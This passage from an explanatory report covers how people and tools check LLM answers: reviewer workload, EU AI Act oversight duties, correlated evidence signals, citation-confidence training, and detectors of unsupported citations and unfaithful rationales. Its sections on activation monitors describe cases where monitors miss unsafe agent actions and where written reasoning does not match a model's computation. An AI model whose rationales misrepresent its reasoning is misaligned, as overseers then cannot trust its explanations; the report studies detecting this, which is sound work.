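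Organisations often underestimate how long it takes to check sources. In the experiment with Theta, people spent an average of 1.08 minutes on an answer if they ignored its links and 2.11 minutes if they opened one. At those rates, 200 answers take 3.6 hours without checking sources and 7 hours with it. A manager who expects 200 reviews in half a day leaves reviewers too little time to check the sources for most of the answers.

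#### More than one reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when working independently of the first. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If they miss errors because they both trust the same fluent explanation, both could miss as many as 20%. The second reviewer therefore shouldn't see the first one's verdict, and ideally neither should see the model's answer until they have made their own judgement.

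Along with the verdict, an organisation should report how well the two reviewers agree, preferably as Cohen's kappa. Low agreement means that the verdict depends on who did the review, but high agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right, since they may share a mistaken belief.

#### Authority and known errors

Reviewers also need the authority to reject an answer. If rejecting one requires a written justification and a manager's approval, while accepting it takes one click, a tired reviewer has an incentive to accept it. A "do more research" button, like the one in the fact-checking experiment, could be a useful middle option for reviewers who doubt an answer but can't yet say what is wrong with it.

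The share of answers that reviewers reject is a poor measure of their work, because it depends on how many of the answers were wrong. Accuracy can be just as misleading. If a system is right 95% of the time, someone who approves all of its next 200 answers will make the correct decision about 190 times and catch none of the ten or so errors. An organisation can learn more by mixing in some answers it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also needs to count how many correct answers they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every wrong answer.

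### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess credit. Most ordinary chatbots and search assistants fall outside this category. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the risk, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

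Awareness may be the easiest of these duties to meet and the least useful by itself. PaperTrail made experienced researchers more wary of a model, but they kept just as much of its text. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

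These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

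## What is gained by combining the kinds of evidence?

A reviewer may see a high token probability, a sensible rationale and a fitting citation beside the same answer. The more these tend to go wrong on the same answers, the less the reviewer gains from having all three instead of one.

### Three signals or one

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal should change someone's mind. It is the share of right answers that have the signal, divided by the share of wrong answers that have it. Suppose a system gets 60% of questions right, so the odds that an answer is right are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

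| Signal | Right answers with it | Wrong answers with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High token probability | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Rationale with no visible mistake | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Citation that supports the answer | 75% | 25% | 3 |

If the signals are independent among right answers and also among wrong ones, a reader can multiply the ratios:

$$1.5 \times 2 \times 1.5 \times 3 = 13.5$$

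Odds of 13.5 correspond to a 93% chance that the answer is right.

Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong answers repeat falsehoods the model memorised in training. The model gives each one a high probability and a fluent rationale, and the search finds a web page with the same mistake. These answers have all three signals. Suppose also that no other wrong answer has a citation that supports it.

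Every percentage in the table stays the same, but the signals now appear together in 25% of wrong answers. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.25, or 6%, of wrong answers. They still appear together in 54% of right answers, so the combined ratio falls from 9 to 0.54/0.25 = 2.16, and the chance that the answer is right is only 76%.

The citation alone would have given 82%. In this example, the other two signals are present for all the wrong answers with a fitting citation but for only 72% of the right ones, so seeing them is weak evidence of a mistake. An organisation can avoid this error by counting how often the signals occur together in a sample of answers it has already checked, instead of multiplying their separate rates.

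Dependence also matters when the signals are alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, considers a monitor that has $n$ chances to raise a false alarm on one harmless task, each with probability $p$. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Flagging an answer whenever any one of several checks fails can increase the share of good answers wrongly flagged. If each of three checks wrongly flags 5% of good answers, together they would wrongly flag 14% if they are independent, and between 5% and 15% otherwise. With ten independent checks, the rate would be 40%. In general, if each of $n$ checks has a probability $p$ of wrongly flagging a good answer, the probability that at least one does so is $1-(1-p)^n$ if they are independent, and otherwise lies between $p$ and $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger).

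### Citations with stated confidence

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format called RAEL (Rational Attribution and Elaboration), in which a model can cite its own memory. The model either copies an extract from a retrieved document or writes down what it recalls from training and states its confidence in that. In one example, the model must name the Olivia Rodrigo album that includes two particular songs, but the documents give a clue about only one of them. The model can supply the missing information from memory, but it has to label what it recalled.

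To train the confidence scores, the researchers had the model write several passages from memory for each question. The target score was the share of passages that contained the correct answer. If the model repeated a falsehood every time, the target would be zero, so this training is more useful against memorised falsehoods than rewarding consistency.

The table compares Llama models trained in the RAEL format with the same models before that training, when they wrote references and answers directly. "Supported" is the share of sentences that their references back up. Expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the recalled references and compares their stated confidence with whether all their facts are true.

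| Model and where the answer was available | Accuracy | Supported | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, documents and memory | 68.0% → 75.9% | 30.5% → 63.7% | 0.17 → 0.10 |
| 8B, memory only | 36.4% → 62.6% | 29.2% → 59.8% | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| 70B, documents and memory | 78.8% → 85.7% | 40.2% → 78.8% | 0.22 → 0.10 |
| 70B, memory only | 47.8% → 75.6% | 43.0% → 75.7% | 0.15 → 0.09 |

The gains are large, but they don't all come from combining citations with confidence. For the 8B model with the answer in both places, training without the RAEL format gave the same accuracy as training with it, but left the supported share at 31.6%. Prompting the untrained model with two examples of the format lowered accuracy to 62.9%. The format improved the citations in that setting, but the higher accuracy came from the training.

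RAEL can also make one source look like two. Jiajun Shen and colleagues looked at questions where a document contained the answer and the model had shown no sign of being able to answer without it. Some of the references the model labelled as its own knowledge still contained the answer, apparently because it had rewritten the document, which the researchers call plagiarism. Training reduced the plagiarism rate from 14.3% to 5.4% for the 8B model, but only from 11.1% to 10.5% for the 70B model.

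They chose not to penalise plagiarism, since a good rewrite may help users. But a reader who sees that a document and a confident recollection agree would reasonably take the recollection as separate support. Some of these recollections may be genuine, because the model could have known facts that the sampling missed.

### Confidence with rationales

Models often overstate their confidence when they explain themselves in free text. In *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had four models classify tweets about disasters and, instead of writing a free-text explanation, copy the words from each tweet that supported their answer as a rationale. For an invented tweet such as "The bridge on Main Street just collapsed", the rationale might be "bridge" and "collapsed".

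Having models extract the words in a tweet that support their prediction could improve their stated confidence, whether they extracted the words before or after predicting. Replacing valid extracts with irrelevant ones significantly lowered the models' confidence, which suggests that the scores respond to the quality of the rationale. The confidence and the rationale are therefore not independent evidence. A reader who finds both convincing has learned little more than from the extract alone, though the extract is easy to check against the tweet. The results may not carry over to long documents, where finding the right words is harder.

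Sun's thesis includes two methods that use highlights, which mark the important parts of the input, to produce more faithful written explanations. One explains predictions, and the other explains the sources of a fact-checking model's uncertainty. Highlights can be hard to interpret by themselves. In one example, the important words in a claim and its evidence might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A written explanation can show how those words are related.

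When highlights guide a rationale, the two should agree by design, so their agreement doesn't confirm that either is right. If the highlights leave out something important, the rationale probably will too.

An explanation of uncertainty, such as "these two articles give different dates", could show readers what to check, which "60% confident" doesn't. In Warren and colleagues' experiment with fact-checking verdicts, however, explanations of uncertainty had no detectable effect on which verdicts people used.

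### Detecting bad citations from inside the model

A model can state a fact correctly and cite the wrong source for it. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, give the example of a correct dose of 100 mg cited to a document that lists 10 mg. They try to detect such citations from four measurements taken inside the model as it writes the citation number.

- How closely the activation at the citation matches those of the source text the model attends to.
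- How much attention goes to the very first token of the input, which models may use when bringing information together.
- How large a change the MLPs make, as a measure of how much the model draws on stored knowledge.
- Whether the changes made by attention and by the MLPs point in the same direction.

Two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model labelled each citation as supported or unsupported. Simple classifiers then learned to predict the labels from the measurements. These are the AUROC values with logistic regression, alongside perplexity, a score based on token probabilities.

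| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 0.670 |
| ReDeEP, an earlier method using internal signals | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| FACTUM | 0.715 | 0.737 |

The improvement of "up to 37.5%" in FACTUM's abstract compares 0.737 with 0.536. Perplexity is a stronger baseline for the 8B model, and FACTUM's gain over it is 0.067. Only a third of the citations that FACTUM flagged for that model were unsupported, though this was better than the 24% for perplexity. The samples were small, with 93 unsupported citations for one model and 107 for the other.

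Dassen and colleagues compared FACTUM only with other methods that use signals from inside the model. None of them uses the cited document, which the labelling model read to decide whether the citation was supported. The internal signals would therefore be most useful where checking every source directly takes too long.

Larger changes by the MLPs were associated with correct citations in both models, which is evidence against the idea that stored knowledge mainly leads to incorrect ones. The result for direction is less clear. On the 8B model, correct citations had higher alignment in the analyses for two classifiers and lower alignment for the third. Dassen and colleagues suggest that larger models use attention and the MLPs for more specialised purposes, but the difference could also come from how each analysis selected its features.

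### Reading an answer with and without its documents

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, look for unsupported words in a finished answer. An open model reads the answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without. For each token, software subtracts one activation from the other:

$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i^{\text{no-ref}}$$

The idea is that the documents should change the activations more coherently at supported tokens. But a token can have indirect support, as when "He is 34 years old" follows from an earlier sentence about a birth year. CORTEX therefore also computes how much of the change remains after subtracting the changes at earlier answer tokens, weighted by attention:

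$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

A small classifier uses both values to score each token. A final smoothing step makes neighbouring tokens more likely to get the same label, because people usually mark whole phrases as unsupported.

Furumai and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth using average precision, which is high when the unsupported tokens rank near the top. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, CORTEX scored 0.594, compared with 0.458 for the best earlier method and 0.050 for token probabilities. Using only the difference between the two readings, CORTEX scored 0.473. Adjusting for earlier tokens raised this to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594. The difference between the two readings was thus only slightly better on its own than the best earlier method, and smoothing can also be added to other methods.

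For whole answers, CORTEX scored higher than the earlier method RAGLens on RAGTruth with Qwen (0.760 against 0.668) but lower with Llama (0.689 against 0.733).

CORTEX can check answers from commercial models whose weights are private, because the model that reads an answer doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. For the same reason, it provides evidence about whether the documents support an answer, but not about what caused the answer. It can also flag a true statement just because the documents don't contain it.

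### Comparing written reasoning with internal circuits

Xu Shen and colleagues combine rationales with attribution graphs, which map the internal features that contribute to an output. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, looks for rationales that don't match the model's computation.

1. In each sentence of the rationale, software picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
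2. It builds an attribution graph for those tokens, and a neural network converts the graph into a vector.
3. It averages the model's activations over the sentence to get another vector, which represents the written text.
4. It arranges each set of vectors into a graph of the whole rationale and measures how different the two graphs are.

Training makes the difference small for rationales that people labelled faithful and large for those they labelled unfaithful. The table compares CIE-Scorer with a language model that judged only the text.

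| Subject | Accuracy, text judge | Accuracy, CIE-Scorer | F1, text judge | F1, CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9% | 69.0% | 59.4 | 60.8 |
| Facts | 61.1% | 78.0% | 67.3 | 71.5 |
| Mathematics | 73.7% | 77.0% | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Biology | 70.2% | 78.0% | 69.2 | 79.7 |

These results don't show how much the attribution graphs contribute. CIE-Scorer was trained on human-labelled examples, while the judge applied a general scoring guide. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. The human labels were also based on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, so CIE-Scorer may have learned to recognise those signs rather than differences between the text and the model's computation.

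The detector also transferred unevenly between subjects. A detector trained on biology did about as well on logic questions as one trained on logic, but most transfers to or from mathematics gave less than half the F1 score of a detector trained on the target subject.

### Do activations add to the visible text?

Since a model computes its activations from text, there is a limit to what they can add. Let $O$ be everything visible to a monitor and $Y$ the outcome it tries to predict. If the activations $A$ can be computed from $O$, then

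$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

This means that the activations contain no further information about the outcome for someone who already has $O$. Gao points out that the activations can still help real monitors, which have limited data and computing power, because the information may be easier to use in that form. The limit also doesn't apply if $O$ is missing part of the text, for example because a provider shows only a summary of the reasoning.

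Gao tested activation monitors in four settings. The activation monitors did better than monitors of visible text in two of them, recognising high-stakes inputs and predicting refusals. In the other two, which involved agents using tools, the results showed only that the activations contained relevant information.

Even monitors that ranked cases well did not always raise useful alarms. Monitors that combined activations with visible information had an AUROC of 0.957 for high-stakes inputs and 0.935 for refusals, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, they detected only 64% and 72%, respectively, of the cases they were meant to catch. In one of the agent settings, an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe action. In the same setting, thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave about 19–20% on the test cases.

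Setting a reliable threshold also takes more data than developers might expect. Gao's method needs at least 59 independent safe examples to establish with 95% confidence that a monitor will raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. The other agent setting had 23 such examples, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold there.

### Does improving one kind of faithfulness harm another?

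A developer who wants more faithful rationales has to choose a faithfulness test to use in training. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how that choice affects results on other tests. The researchers sampled several rationales for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring rationale or to prefer it over the lowest-scoring one, and evaluated the trained model with the other tests.

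One study used tests that edit the written reasoning, for example by replacing it with meaningless symbols, and tests that make the model forget the knowledge behind a step. With three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, training on an editing test improved results on the forgetting test in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the forgetting test improved results on the editing tests in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions.

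Improvements carried over less reliably from one editing test to another: they carried over in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. This may be because a model does well on the inserted-mistake test by changing its answer when the reasoning changes, but on the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer when only the wording changes. A model that is too sensitive to wording could pass the first and fail the second.

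These counts show how often a score rose, not by how much. In the strongest case on the science questions, training with meaningless symbols raised the forgetting score by 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, about 83% of the gain from training on that test directly. Sun and colleagues reduced the conflicts somewhat by merging models trained on different tests. These results make a high score on one faithfulness test weak evidence that a rationale would pass another.

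### When the signals disagree about Kampala

Disagreements between signals can show what to check next. Passage [1] in these cases is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda".

#### The source supports the answer, but removing it changes nothing

The model replies "Kampala [1]" and gives the same answer when the cited passage is removed. It probably learned the fact in training or got it from another passage. The cited passage may still have made "Kampala" more probable, even if the model didn't need it.

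A developer should first check whether the probability fell, then look for copies of the fact and remove them all. If the answer stays the same, the developer should then change the capital to Jinja, another Ugandan city, in every passage. If the model still answers "Kampala", the answer probably comes from its weights.

#### The model is confident, but the source doesn't support it

The model gives "Kampala" a probability of 0.96 but cites a passage about coffee exports. It may have used passage [1] and written the wrong citation number, as with the 100 mg dose. It may instead have answered from memory, which would be correct here but could be wrong for a less familiar question.

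The quickest check is whether the other retrieved passages support the claim. If none do, someone needs to find a source elsewhere. Asking the model again, or asking how sure it is, won't reliably expose a memorised falsehood.

#### The rationale names one passage, but ablation points to another

Suppose passage [2] contains the sentence "Uganda's capital, Kampala, lies near Lake Victoria". The model writes "Document 1 names Kampala as the capital", but removing passage [1] leaves its probability of answering "Kampala" at 0.96, while removing passage [2] lowers it to 0.70.

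The rationale may name the wrong passage, perhaps because passage [1] is the more obvious match. The ablation could also mislead. If software deletes passage [1] and renumbers the rest, passage [2] moves to the front, where the model may give it more weight.

To check for this, the developer can replace each passage in turn with unrelated text of the same length, leaving the numbers alone. If passage [2] still matters more, they can change the city to Jinja in one passage, then only in the other. If the answer follows passage [2] both times, that would be good evidence that the rationale is wrong. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the model may treat conflicting passages differently from passages that agree.

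### What the extra evidence costs

The methods differ in how much they need from the model that wrote the answer.

| Method | Extra work | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| RAEL | Longer answers, plus training for the best results | A prompt; weights for training |
| FACTUM | Measurements at every citation, and labelled citations for training | Weights of the model that wrote the answer |
| CORTEX | Two readings of every answer, and labelled words for training | Weights of any suitable open model |
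| CIE-Scorer | Attribution graphs for every sentence, and labelled rationales for training | Weights of the model that wrote the rationale, and a matching replacement model |

Attribution graphs are the most computationally demanding kind of evidence. An earlier method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of the four question sets, even with an 80-gigabyte graphics processor. CIE-Scorer traces only selected tokens, which cut peak memory by about half. It also cut running time by 68% and 47% on the two sets where the earlier method could run.

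Good labels are also scarce. Furumai and colleagues know of only one public dataset for retrieval systems in which people have marked unsupported text precisely enough to test individual tokens.

Readers also need time to understand each extra display, and one persuasive signal can discourage them from using another. In the medical experiment, participants opened fewer links after seeing the step-by-step uncertainty display.

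### Several signals on one screen

LLM-FACETS, an auditing tool by Lucas and colleagues, puts several kinds of evidence in one browser interface. They designed it for technical experts, subject specialists, and compliance officers, who may not know how to program. It shows token probabilities, along with three scores for systems that retrieve documents.

- *Faithfulness* measures whether the retrieved text supports each claim in the answer. (This is citation support without the citations, and doesn't show what caused the answer.)
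- *Answer relevance* measures whether the reply addresses the question.
- *Context relevance* measures how much of the retrieved text is useful for the question.

Faithfulness and context relevance scores can together help locate a problem. If a user asks for the capital of Uganda, the system retrieves only passages about coffee, and the model answers "Kampala", both scores should be low, which suggests that the search failed. If the system instead retrieves "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the model answers "Entebbe", context relevance should be high and faithfulness low, so the fault is more likely in how the model used the passage.

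The language models that calculate these scores, known as judges, can also make mistakes. Lucas and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour longer answers, answers from related models, and whichever answer they see first, an effect that can shift results by 5 to 15 percentage points. LLM-FACETS can therefore compare the verdicts of several judges, which helps most when their weaknesses differ.

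The tool can also calculate several metrics for the same property, and high scores on all of them may look like more evidence than they are. Lucas and colleagues compared 18 of the tool's metric implementations with standard software libraries. This checks whether the tool calculates the scores correctly, but it doesn't test whether the scores help people judge answers better.
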